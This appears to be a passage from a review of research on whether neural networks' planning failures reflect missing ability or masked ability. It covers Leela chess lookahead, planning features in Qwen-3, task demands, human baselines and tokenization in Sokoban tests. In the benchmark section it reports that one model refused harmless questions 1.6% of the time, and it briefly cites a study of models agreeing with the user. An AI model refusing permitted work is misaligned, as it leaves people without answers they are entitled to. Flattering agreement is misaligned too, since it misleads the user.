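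The lookahead thus appears to run in much the same way when the network fails. The forgotten puzzles differ in the kind of move that the solution requires. The best line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. In 63.4%, the solution is lost only at the network's last step, the feed-forward part of the final layer.

The researchers suspected a learned tendency toward safe play. To measure it, they used the chess program Stockfish 8, which scores a board on human-readable concepts such as king safety. For a concept *c*, they computed

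Δ*c*<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) · Δ*c*<sub>*m*</sub>,

where π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move *m*, and Δ*c*<sub>*m*</sub> is how much the move changes the score for the concept. The sum is the average change in, say, king safety if one picks moves according to that layer. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favored moves that threatened the opponent's pieces and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favored moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

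This is only a correlation, so they steered the network away from safe moves. They used positions from ordinary games rather than puzzles to calculate a direction in the activations that changes the concept score. The best setting, applied at layer 13, put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the same setting, the network recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the setting.

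Leela's network learns to predict which moves the search program will explore most, so a wrong answer to a puzzle could still be a correct prediction. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with its training settings on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move, so the network's output is also wrong by its own training standard. Positions like these probably never came up in training, and the network may be carrying over a tendency toward safe play that works well in ordinary games.

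In practice, the search corrects most of these errors. When the engine can examine only one position, it plays the network's top move and solves none of the forgotten puzzles. With 8 positions it solves 53.7%, and with 2,048 it solves 99.1%. A test of the complete engine would therefore miss a failure that shows up when the network is tested alone.

### Whether the middle layers were right by chance

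The network has many layers, and reading a move from each one gives another chance to match the solution. Simple rules would also produce matches. Early layers favor captures, and 77.9% of the solutions to the forgotten puzzles are captures. A layer that favors dramatic moves will select many correct sacrifices without representing the moves that follow.

Finding lookahead in a puzzle does not rule this out, because the winning move might have ranked first without it. To address this, Sandmann and colleagues cut attention weights and read the result at layer 13. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the patching test had detected lookahead and the winning move ranked first at that layer.

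| Attention weights removed | Winning move lost first place |
|---|---:|
| From the third move's square to the first, in head 12 of layer 12 | 29.9% |
| The same weight, and the matching one in a head of layer 13 | 44.4% |
| All 4,095 other weights in head 12 of layer 12 | 9.8% |
| The largest other weight in that head | 5.8% |
| The largest other weight in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

So in a good share of these puzzles, the solution ranked first at layer 13 because of lookahead. The true share may be higher, since information about the third move can also take other routes. Some of the remaining solutions may have come from simple rules. The winning move often ranked first only narrowly, with a median probability of 39%, which explains why even the control cuts sometimes displaced it.

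The test covers only part of the collection, because the winning move ranked first at layer 13 in only 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles. In the others, it had ranked first at an earlier layer but no longer did by layer 13. If it ranked first only at layer 5, a head in layer 12 can't have put it there, so the case for lookahead is much weaker in those puzzles.

Leela has a second output that estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that this output does not detect the win on the puzzle board in the forgotten puzzles. Its average estimate of a win there was only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the board after the winning move above the board after the move the network chose, but this result is weaker than it sounds because each rating comes from a new forward pass on a board where the move has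 already been made.

The same caution applies to the requirement about later moves. If a network finds the checkmate after the sacrifice, this shows that it can find a checkmate one move away, but not that it foresaw the checkmate when it chose the sacrifice.

There is good evidence that the network solves some of these puzzles internally, but for many of them this is unproven. The best evidence is the cutting experiment, because it tests the same forward pass that produces the wrong answer.

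### Whether steering reveals the solution or supplies it

The 71.7% recovery rate has a similar problem. Steering might allow a finished solution to reach the output, or it might push the network toward aggressive moves, which would help in these puzzles because 98.3% of the solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

The results on the general set suggest that steering does some of both. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Altogether the network gained 519 puzzles, and these rates imply that around 240 of them had never been solved at any layer. In those cases, steering can't have revealed a solution that some layer already ranked first, though the lookahead might have been partly complete. The network also lost 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

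Two further checks support the idea that steering removes an obstacle. First, Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their directions merely represent types of move. Concepts that were better at identifying captures, checks and sacrifices tended to recover more puzzles (rank correlation 0.45), but three of the four safety-related concepts worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. Second, random directions were much less effective.

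Second, they steered at layer 2 and tracked the winning move's probability through the rest of the network. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. If steering had supplied the solution, the probability should have risen early and stayed high. Steering instead seems to work mainly by weakening the late shift toward safety.

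Even so, a weaker late shift would help any aggressive move that was already a strong candidate, whether lookahead or a simple rule had made it one. A more decisive test would steer the network and cut the lookahead pathway at the same time. If the network still recovered the solutions, the push toward aggression would be enough to explain the recovery. Without that test, it would be a mistake to treat 71.7% as the share of failures in which lookahead had found the answer.

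The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they ran the causal tests on only one network. They also cite two studies of language models, neither about planning, in which a correct answer was readable in the middle layers and lost in the late ones. In one study, the prompt contained false examples, and in the other, the model tended to agree with the user.

### A verb chosen before its number

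*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests Qwen-3 models on the choice between "a" and "an", as in the astronomer example. One prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". In a second task, the model has to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with the verb "is", because the number to come is 1.

The common form is easier for the models than the rare one. Of the 458 prompts in the first task, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". Every model was right on more than 80% of the "a" prompts, but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote "a" for every prompt. Only the model with 14 billion parameters (14B) reached 80% on the "an" prompts, and the 4B and 8B models scored between it and the two smallest. In the verb task, models smaller than 8B mostly failed when the answer was "is", and the rest were right every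 time.

A model could fail the verb task because it can't subtract. To test for this, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb themselves, sometimes the wrong one, and let the models write the number. The small models wrote the right number even after the wrong verb, producing sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the arithmetic but hadn't used it to choose the verb.

The larger models did much worse on the number when the verb was wrong. After an incorrect "is", they tended to write 1, which agrees with the verb but is the wrong number of dogs. A test that scored only the number would rank the models with better grammar as worse at subtraction.

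"There are 1 dog" is weaker evidence of hidden competence than the chess results, because the model may have computed the 1 only when it had to write it. In that case, it had computed nothing about the number when it chose the verb, so there was no lookahead that failed to reach the output. A chess network can likewise find the checkmate once the sacrifice is on the board without having foreseen it, so success at the later step is little evidence of lookahead at the earlier one.

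Hanna and Ameisen found features for the upcoming word, such as "accountant", at the last word of the prompt, before the model had produced the article. They call these planning features, and found some even in models that did badly on the task. In the 14B model, they traced how these features activate others that promote "an".

They then changed the strength of these features. When a model had correctly written "an", setting its planning features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had failed to write "an", multiplying them by five sharply raised the probability of "an", including in the 4B and 8B models, while multiplying randomly chosen features by five did not help. The changes had almost no effect on prompts that call for "a". Since "a" is far more common in English, a model can write it by default and needs the planned word mainly when the default is wrong.

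Here too, the intervention itself might have produced the answer. An "accountant" feature might directly promote "an" because the two words often occur together. To check this, the researchers strengthened the planning features again while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and the strengthening lowered the probability of the right article about as often as it raised it. The planning features therefore need other features to turn a planned word into the right article. When the researchers strengthened planning features in the middle of unrelated stories, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it.

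This suggests that the 4B and 8B models have a usable connection from the planned word to the article. Some trace of the planned word must also have been present when these models failed, because multiplying an absent feature by five would still give zero.

But the 4B and 8B models may have barely formed a plan when they fail on "an" prompts, since they have far fewer planning features active than when they succeed. In Leela, by contrast, the tests found lookahead in most of the failures. A fivefold boost may therefore be compensating for a weak plan rather than uncovering one that something else had suppressed. Hanna and Ameisen call these mechanisms "nascent", and incomplete competence seems a better description of them than masked competence. The method that extracts features can miss some, but this could explain the gap only if it missed more of them in failures than in successes.

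The smallest models rarely have any active planning features, so they probably fail because the mechanism is missing. The 14B model has many active planning features whether it succeeds or fails. Although it makes fewer errors than the 4B and 8B models, its errors are therefore better candidates for masked lookahead. In a Spanish version of the task, where the models choose between "el" and "la", the researchers found few planning features, and strengthening them had little effect.

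Even the successes involve very short plans. The article comes just before the noun, so one could argue that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models also seem to plan. Still, preparing one word in advance takes far less lookahead than foreseeing the reply to a sacrifice in chess.

### Mechanistic interference

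Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic interference" for failures in which a network has learned a way to solve a problem but a different process gets in the way. They count it as an auxiliary factor. Their human example is a bilingual child who does badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other keep intruding.

The clearest example of a gap between competence and performance in a network comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on these problems, and it first memorized answers from its training examples. It later developed a general circuit that could also solve new problems, but its score on them stayed low until further training removed the memorized answers, which were still influencing the output.

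During that period, a researcher who looked only at the test score would have concluded that the network had not learned modular addition. But the network already had the general circuit and did not need the memorized answers to solve new problems, so its failure is easy to describe as masked competence.

Leela fits the description less neatly because the late layers that interfere with its lookahead are also a large part of why it plays well. Its lookahead supports one move while the late layers favor a safer one. But reading moves from layer 13 instead of the output lowers Leela's rating by about 600 points, and layer 13 has the right first move on only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves.

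In discussing task demands, Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether a failure comes from the parts of a system that explain its successes or from other parts. By that criterion, memorized answers count as an obstacle to adding new numbers. A preference for safe moves is harder to classify, since it probably contributes to many of Leela's good moves in ordinary games.

Whether Leela's wrong move shows a lack of competence depends on which ability is being judged. If the ability is calculating a forced line, Leela's tendency to favor safe moves is an auxiliary factor, and Leela can be competent and still play the wrong move. If the ability is choosing the best move, it includes weighing danger against attack, which Leela does badly in these positions. The failure is then closer to one of competence than of performance.

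A similar question arises on a smaller scale with the Qwen-3 models, where the frequent "a" competes with the planned "an" much as safe moves compete with the sacrifice. In the 4B and 8B models, though, "a" may win mostly because the plan to write "an" is so weak.

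## Task framing and fair comparison with people

Leela's preference for safe moves is an obstacle inside the network. A test can add others through its instructions, examples and required answer format. Psychologists call these added obstacles "task demands".

A task with fewer demands isn't necessarily easier. Hu and Frank (2024) explain this with arithmetic in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the same sum into a word problem requires the solver to understand a story as well. In block stacking, extra blocks make the planning harder, while requiring a fixed phrasing for every move adds a demand that isn't planning.

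A model can plan correctly and still fail a test because it misread the problem. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) used the block problems from Valmeekam and colleagues' benchmark and found that models often mistook the starting arrangement when given the original prompt. The researchers therefore had the model first restate the arrangement, in a form like "yellow on red; blue; orange", and then write out the intermediate arrangements as it planned. Restating the start helps only with reading, but writing out the intermediate arrangements helps the model keep track of the blocks, which is part of planning, so a better score under this prompt could come from help with reading or help with planning.

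The examples in a prompt matter too. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 did better than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with Valmeekam and colleagues' prompts, but found no such difference on the paper's own block problems. After inspecting the prompts, the researchers concluded that a prompt with a single example needs careful crafting, while prompts with several examples are more robust. The problems also differed, so the wording of the prompts may not fully explain the result.

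Notation had a large effect on GPT-4's performance. It solved 210 of Valmeekam and colleagues' 600 problems when they were written in plain English, and 106 when the same problems were written in the formal language that planning programs use.

### Judgments and probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so researchers can test what it has learned without asking it a question. Hu and Levy (2023) compared this method with asking questions in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. One of their sentence pairs is "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

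To measure the probabilities directly, a researcher gives the model each sentence and multiplies the probabilities of its words:

*P*(sentence) = *P*(Every) × *P*(child | Every) × *P*(has | Every child) × *P*(studied | Every child has).

The first two factors are the same for both sentences. Suppose the model gives "has" a probability of 0.04 after "Every child" and "have" a probability of 0.002, and gives "studied" 0.001 after either verb. The grammatical sentence is then 20 times as probable as the other, so the model passes. The test only compares the two probabilities, so it doesn't matter that both are very low.

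To ask for a judgment, the researcher lists the two sentences as 1 and 2, asks which is better English, and compares the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". The model might give "1" a higher probability whichever sentence comes first. It would then score 50% over both orders, the same as chance, even though it assigns the grammatical sentence 20 times the probability of the other. To answer correctly, the model must interpret the question, compare the sentences and match the better one to its number. Similarly, children can recognize a well-formed sentence long before they can explain the rule behind it.

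Hu and Levy tested six models, the most capable of which were versions of GPT-3.5. Direct measurement almost always gave the best results. The models' answers agreed less with the direct measurements as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer such a question is not conclusive evidence that it doesn't know the grammar.

Hu and Frank confirmed this in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the gap between the two methods generally shrinks as models get larger. In one model, it also shrank during training. The exceptions were two model families whose answers on grammar stayed close to chance at every size. Millière and Rathkopf accept Hu and Frank's interpretation because they think judging a sentence is a different ability from being sensitive to its grammar. But none of the 13 models was trained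 to follow instructions, and all are small by current standards. If the trend continues, asking should lower the best current models' scores only slightly on questions this simple.

The linguist Roni Katzir objects to separating competence from performance in models. A person who stumbles over a nested sentence can recover with more time, but a model computes the same probabilities every time, so in his view its failures directly reflect its competence. Hu and Levy reply that a model's probabilities may contain information that it can't use when asked a question. Their reply is convincing for sentence pairs, because measuring the probabilities directly reveals information that is missing from the model's answer.

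Hu and Frank also compared producing an answer with choosing one from a list. On puzzles about patterns of digits, models did better when choosing, and again the difference was greater for smaller models. On trick questions, such as one about the price of a coat when a chair costs $10 more than the coat, the link between model size and this difference was not statistically significant. Choosing isn't always easier. Hu and Frank cite a study in which models did better at producing answers, perhaps because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

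These methods are harder to apply to planning. A researcher could compare the probabilities a model gives to a valid plan and an invalid one. But the model might give the invalid plan a lower probability because it breaks an obvious rule, and still be unable to find a valid plan. The comparison would then remove part of the ability along with the task demands. A better test would compare two legal first moves. In the earlier example, where a red block sits on the blue one that has to go on the yellow one, the model could lift either the red block or the yellow one, and only the goal makes red the better choice. However, a model that always unstacks everything first would also pass this test.

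### Firestone's three rules

Firestone used research on image recognition to derive three rules for comparing people and machines: machines should work under human limits, humans should work under machine limits, and the task should suit each.

For a fair comparison with people, a machine needs human limits when it has information or speed that they lack. Changes too small for people to see can make an image network call a picture of a cat a dog. The network receives the exact digital file, while the eye blurs fine detail, so this mistake may not show the deep difference from human vision that some researchers saw in it. When Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks, an attack had to add features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.

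According to Firestone, game-playing programs may see the whole map at all times and react faster than any person. A program with these advantages may win without planning any further ahead than its opponent. A fair test of planning would hide the parts of the map that a person can't see and slow the program to human speed.

When a test restricts how a machine can answer, the people it is compared with should face the same restrictions. One image network labeled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from a short list of such labels, people picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict. In a planning test, the experimenter could give people the problem as text, allow no scratch paper, and have them write each action in a set phrase without changing earlier answers. If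 many more people failed under these conditions than without them, the conditions would explain part of the gap between people and models.

In other cases, giving both sides the same test makes the comparison unfair. Psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money, because money would mean nothing to a rat. In one study, people could recognize an object from a small piece of a picture, but their accuracy collapsed when the piece lost some crucial detail. The accuracy of image networks declined gradually, which seemed to be a basic difference between networks and people. But the researchers had selected the pieces by testing people. When another group selected pieces by testing the network, the network's accuracy collapsed in the same way.

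A block-stacking task could be presented to a person as a picture, to a language model as sentences and to a planning program in formal notation. The starting arrangement, the goal and the legal moves have to stay the same. Even then, one version could make useful information easier to find. A picture makes it easy to see which blocks have nothing on top, while a reader has to work this out unless the sentences list them.

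People and machines can still perform differently under fair conditions. Firestone describes nine image networks that could learn to tell whether two shapes touch but stayed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. He argues that this failure reflects a real lack of competence.

### Equal preparation

Experimenters often prepare people for a test much better than they prepare models. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a study in which Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at subject-verb agreement across embedded clauses. In "The dogs that the boy who the teachers know feeds bark", for instance, "feeds" has to agree with "boy", although "teachers" is closer.

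Andrew Lampinen re-examined this result in 2023. He pointed out that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received the test items with no context. When he put a few examples into the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

The examples more likely showed the models what the task was than taught them English agreement, which is hard to learn from a few sentences. Anyone who still discounts the models' success because they were given examples would have to discount the people's too, since the people had also had training.

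### The human baseline for stacking blocks

Valmeekam and colleagues tested 50 people to check that their block problems are easy for humans. They recruited the participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person read the same description of the rules as the models, saw an example problem with its solution, and then solved one problem drawn at random from the set. The instructions recommended pen and paper. Participants started with a bonus of 50 cents, which increased to a dollar if their plan was valid and was taken away if it was invalid.

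Valmeekam and colleagues describe the interface's two phases in an earlier version of the paper. People first wrote a plan in their own words, then translated it by picking the closest match for each step from a list of actions. A program checked the result.

Of the 50 people, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan. Of those 39 plans, 35 were also optimal, though the instructions did not require it. This suggests that most people did not simply unstack everything first.

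The models worked under different conditions:

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Problems** | One each | The whole set |
| **Worked example** | One, shown on screen | One or none, in the prompt |
| **Aids** | Pen and paper | Written reasoning, in one version only |
| **Form of answer** | Own words, then a list of actions | Text that a program converted into actions |
| **Reward** | Bonus for a valid plan | None |

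Some of these differences favored the people. Translating the plan gave them a second look at it, and the list prevented phrasing errors. A model's answer, however, counted as wrong if the program could not extract a plan. The lack of paper probably explains little of GPT-4's failure, because the model solved only slightly more problems when the researchers had it write out the arrangement before and after every action.

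With 50 people, the margin of error for the human success rate runs from about 65% to 87%, well above GPT-4's score of about 34%. But 11 of the 50 failed, and nobody would conclude that those 11 can't plan. They may have misread a rule or lost track of a block, and the same explanations are worth considering when a model fails.

### How far ahead people look

A valid plan doesn't show how far ahead a person looked. To estimate this, psychologists fit a search program to people's moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 12 quadrillion positions, so players have plenty of opportunity to look ahead.

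The program gives each position *s* a quick score,

*V*(*s*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) + noise,

where *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) is the number of times that pattern *i* appears on the board and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of that pattern. It then follows the most promising move and scores the opponent's replies. In the researchers' illustration, the move that looks best at first has a score of 2.3, which falls to 0.3 once the program considers the best reply. Another move, with a score of 1.8, is now ahead, so the program explores that one next. In this way it builds a tree of possible continuations.

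A program that searched perfectly would be a poor model of a person, so the researchers gave theirs human limits. It drops branches that look weak, and before each move it ignores some patterns at random, as a distracted player might overlook them.

Fitting the program to a player means finding the settings that make that player's moves most probable. These include the weights, the amount of noise, the rate of overlooked patterns and the size of the tree. Suppose a player regularly avoids moves that look strong but lose two turns later. A program with a small tree would often choose those moves, so a larger tree fits this player better. Planning depth is the number of moves, by both players, in the best line of the fitted tree.

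When the researchers fitted the program to some of a player's moves, it predicted about 41% of that player's other moves exactly, far more than chance. Its search also resembled what players did while thinking, with correlations of 0.35 with the time they took and 0.54 with where they looked. This evidence matters because a player could also avoid losing moves by recognizing bad patterns, without searching. The researchers found that their method can tell deeper search from changes in pattern weights, at least for patterns the program includes.

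Thirty people then played five sessions each. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their rating by 90 points overall. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked patterns. Practice thus improved the players' planning and also reduced the lapses of attention that had kept them from playing as well as they could.

A second experiment limited players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned further ahead but did not play any better, so their results alone would not have revealed the deeper planning. The fitted program suggests that they also overlooked more patterns, which canceled the benefit of planning further ahead.

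The estimated depth of four to six moves is higher than players' own reports and some earlier estimates. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the later moves are only loosely planned, and that their program often keeps searching after its choice is settled. A rule that stops the search earlier lowers the estimated depth, but the effect of practice remains, so that effect is better supported than the estimate itself. The evidence for it still comes from behavior and eye movements, not from interventions like those on Leela's activations.

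Estimates of planning depth also depend on the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* fitted search programs to people's play in a gem-collecting game whose problems required looking one to eight steps ahead. In each group, the best-fitting program searched exactly as deep as the problems required. Someone who looks one step ahead in an easy problem may well be able to look eight steps ahead in a harder one, so an easy test provides little evidence of a person's limit.

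A fair comparison also depends on how experienced the people are. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* treats van Opheusden and colleagues' program, at a depth of about five, as a model of a player with hours of practice, and contrasts it with a simpler program for people new to a game. The people in the block-stacking study had seen one example, so their 78% is a beginners' score.

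### Prompts that supply part of the plan

Framing can also raise a model's score without any planning by the model. An example in the prompt may have a solution that nearly fits the test problem, so the model only needs to copy it and change the names.

One of Valmeekam and colleagues' transcripts shows what such copying can look like, though here it led to a failure. GPT-4 had to deliver packages by airplane. In the example, a package was at another airport, so the plan was to fly there, load it, fly back and unload it. In the test problem, the packages were already where the plane was and had to go to the other airport. GPT-4 still flew away first, then tried to load packages that weren't there. The same sequence would have been a valid plan if the test problem had been more like the example.

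A researcher can check for copying by changing the example in the prompt. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with block problems that an older model, Instruct-GPT3, had solved. Its accuracy dropped, which they took as a sign that it relied on matching patterns. But they reported the test only for problems the model had already solved. Some of those successes were lucky, so it would probably have failed some of the problems after any change of prompt. Retesting its failures with the new example would show how much of the drop was due to luck.

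Feedback can also supply part of the plan. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues his questioners gave without noticing. Valmeekam and colleagues warn of the same effect when a person keeps pointing out flaws in a model's plan until it works, because the person may be doing the planning.

They replaced the person with a program that reports which action failed and which condition it did not meet. GPT-4 solved the airplane problem on its sixth plan, after five such reports. It also solved 41 of 50 block problems that it had previously failed, with up to 15 rounds of feedback on each. The researchers argue that an automatic checker avoids the Clever Hans problem. The checker doesn't hint at the solution, but it tracks which conditions hold at each step, which a planner working alone has to do itself. GPT-4 and the checker therefore produced the 41 successes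 together, and the researchers rightly reported them separately from GPT-4's unaided score.

### One correct answer and consistent success

A single correct answer may also depend on how the question happened to be worded. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably models answer questions when the wording or details change. Their benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that require the same skill. Some questions involve following objects through a series of moves, but the benchmark isn't a planning test.

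The researchers put every question to each of 18 models six times. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the probability that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. A model with five correct answers has a single-try score of 83%, but its score for consistency is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the consistency scores of a family's four questions gives the probability that all 16 answers are correct.

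| Model | Single try | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of the lost points are unrelated to the skills under test. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions are harmless, and these refusals alone lowered its family score by 4.4 percentage points.

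Kelly and colleagues compare these scores with the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is correct, which is close to 100% for every model. They treat the difference as a measure of how often a model that can solve a family fails to solve it reliably. This standard for "can solve" is generous, since success on the easiest of the four questions is enough.

The pattern of errors is better evidence. In the top 12 models, most question families with any failure had just one question that caused trouble, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others. A model that lacked a skill should fail most of the questions in a family, whereas this pattern is what one would expect if the model has the skill but something in a particular question interferes.

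Different models often have trouble with the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions together had only 11. The researchers had checked the variant for ambiguity and found none. In 8% of all wrong answers, the models had solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one they were given, or had accepted a false premise.

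Kelly and colleagues also gave each original question to four people, who could use pen and paper but no calculator, web search or copying and pasting, to match the models' conditions. On the final set, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, and all four were right on 86 of the 136 questions. These figures can't show whether people are more reliable than the models. The researchers had kept only questions that at least three of the four people solved and at least one model got wrong, which favors people in the comparison. Also, no one answered the variants or answered the same question twice, so there is no human score to compare with the models' family scores.

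## Tokenization and the form of the input

A person reading a planning puzzle sees characters arranged on a page, but a language model receives a list of numbers, each standing for one token. A program called a tokenizer converts the text by matching pieces of it to entries in a fixed vocabulary. According to Ma and Rui, Llama-3.1-70B's vocabulary has 128,256 entries and Gemma-3-27B's has 262,208. Common words usually get one token, while rarer strings get several.

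The table shows how a tokenizer might split a word, a number and two rows from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them. In the rows, # is a wall, @ the player, $ a box, the period a target and each hyphen an empty square. Real splits vary between models, and the last three in the table are made up.

| Text | Possible split | Tokens |
|---|---|---:|
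| strawberry | str + aw + berry | 3 |
| 1024 | 102 + 4 | 2 |
| `########` | `########` | 1 |
| `#@-$--.#` | `#@` + `-$` + `--` + `.#` | 4 |

"Strawberry" contains three r's, but none of its tokens is an r, so a model can count the r's only if it has learned how each token is spelled. When "1024" is split into "102" and "4", the token "102" stands for 1,020 rather than 102.

The two Sokoban rows are equally wide, and a person sees at once which wall square is above the target. The model receives one token for the first row and four for the second. The target is in the seventh column but the fourth token, so finding the square above it requires information about how many characters each token covers.

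Researchers can avoid this problem by designing their own format. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mazes with one token per cell. Each row has 17 cells and a line-break token, so each cell comes 18 tokens after the one above it. *AlphaMaze* (2025) gives every cell one token for its coordinates and another for its walls. But a model has to learn such a format in training, and most planning tests use ordinary text.

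### From a misread board to a wrong plan

In the second Sokoban row, the correct answer is to move right four times, once to reach the box and three times to push it. If a model places the target one column too far left, it will write three moves. That plan would solve the board as the model read it, but it fails on the real one.

A model could also read the board correctly, decide to push the box all the way to the target, and miscount the moves when writing them. Or it could choose the right object and write the wrong name, such as "block 112" for "block 12". In both cases the model chose sound steps but wrote an invalid plan. A program that only checks the plan can't distinguish these errors from bad planning.

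### Counting squares in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a corridor one square wide. The player starts at one end, the target is at the other, and a single box lies between them. The model only has to write the same direction the right number of times. The corridors range from 5 to 100 squares in length, and each appears in four orientations.

The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, which all write out reasoning before they answer but are not among the best current models. Accuracy was fairly high for short corridors, fell once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and approached zero for the longest corridors.

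Monti and colleagues blame counting. If a model has a probability *p* of miscounting at each square, its chance of getting through a corridor of length ℓ is about

(1 − *p*)<sup>ℓ</sup>.

With a 2% risk of error at each square, the model would succeed 82% of the time at 10 squares, 36% at 50 and 13% at 100. This shows how small risks add up, but it fits the results only loosely, because the formula gives the steepest drop at the start, whereas the models held up at first and then declined quickly. GPT-5-mini also had an unexplained peak at around 50 squares, which the researchers suspect comes from memorization.

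Some answers would have put the player on the target, where the box should be. The researchers treat this as a sign that the models do not follow the rules of the game. But a single extra move would be enough to cause this, so it could be another counting error.

Their second experiment is better evidence because the model didn't have to do the planning. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in a formal language, and a conventional planning program found the solution. Accuracy improved modestly. The description contained a syntax error in 7 of 320 runs, so most of the remaining failures came from descriptions that were well formed but wrong. In many of these failures, the plan went in the right direction but stopped too soon. The planning program can't have caused them, since it correctly solved the problem it received.

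The results from Monti and colleagues show that a model can fail a planning test because it misjudges the size of the map. They don't show that the tokenizer is responsible, because the researchers never varied it. GPT-5-mini did worse on vertical corridors, where each square is on a separate line. These corridors should probably have been easier if the only problem were that tokens merge neighboring squares. The researchers suspect that the many line breaks made them harder.

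Research on spelling also suggests caution. Monti and colleagues cite a benchmark by Uzan and Pinter on which word length and the true number of letters affected counting errors more than tokenization did. They also cite Xu and Ma, who found that models can count letters but often fail to unless prompted to reason step by step. The word is split into the same tokens with or without that prompt, so the split makes counting harder but not impossible. These results are about letters, so they are only indirect evidence about plans.

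### One board in several forms

A more direct test keeps the planning problem fixed and changes how it is presented. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same boards both as images and as text grids. They asked the models to solve whole puzzles and to answer simpler questions, such as which row and column a marked square is in.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model, had great trouble reading the images. In 78% of the cases where it wrongly predicted the result of a single move, it had also misplaced the player. Printing row and column numbers along the edge of the image raised its accuracy at locating squares from 23% to 75% and the share of mazes it solved from 14% to 39%.

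The researchers then trained only the part of the model that processes images, using questions about what is where on a board. They left the language part unchanged.

| Task for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Text grid | Image | Image, after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Locate a marked square | 83.3% | 23.3% | 90.8% |
| Predict the result of one move | 81.0% | 50.0% | 89.3% |
| Solve Sokoban, up to three moves at a time | 32.4% | 5.8% | 20.4% |
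| Solve a maze in one answer | 48.9% | 13.8% | 67.1% |

The image training included no mazes or solutions, so the model already had the ability to solve many of the mazes it had failed. Training the language part on complete Sokoban solutions did not help. After the image training, the model also solved more mazes from images than from text, where it reached 52.0%. Since the same language part handles both, the text grid had probably also been limiting the model's performance.

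The two strongest models in the study did about as well with images of the board as with text. GPT-6.1 solved 62% of the Sokoban puzzles from images in a single answer and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82%, and switching to text changed these scores by less than five percentage points. When the models could see the updated board after every few moves, 131 of their 140 failures ended with a push that made the puzzle unsolvable. Misreading the board explains little here, and Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that these models fail at planning.

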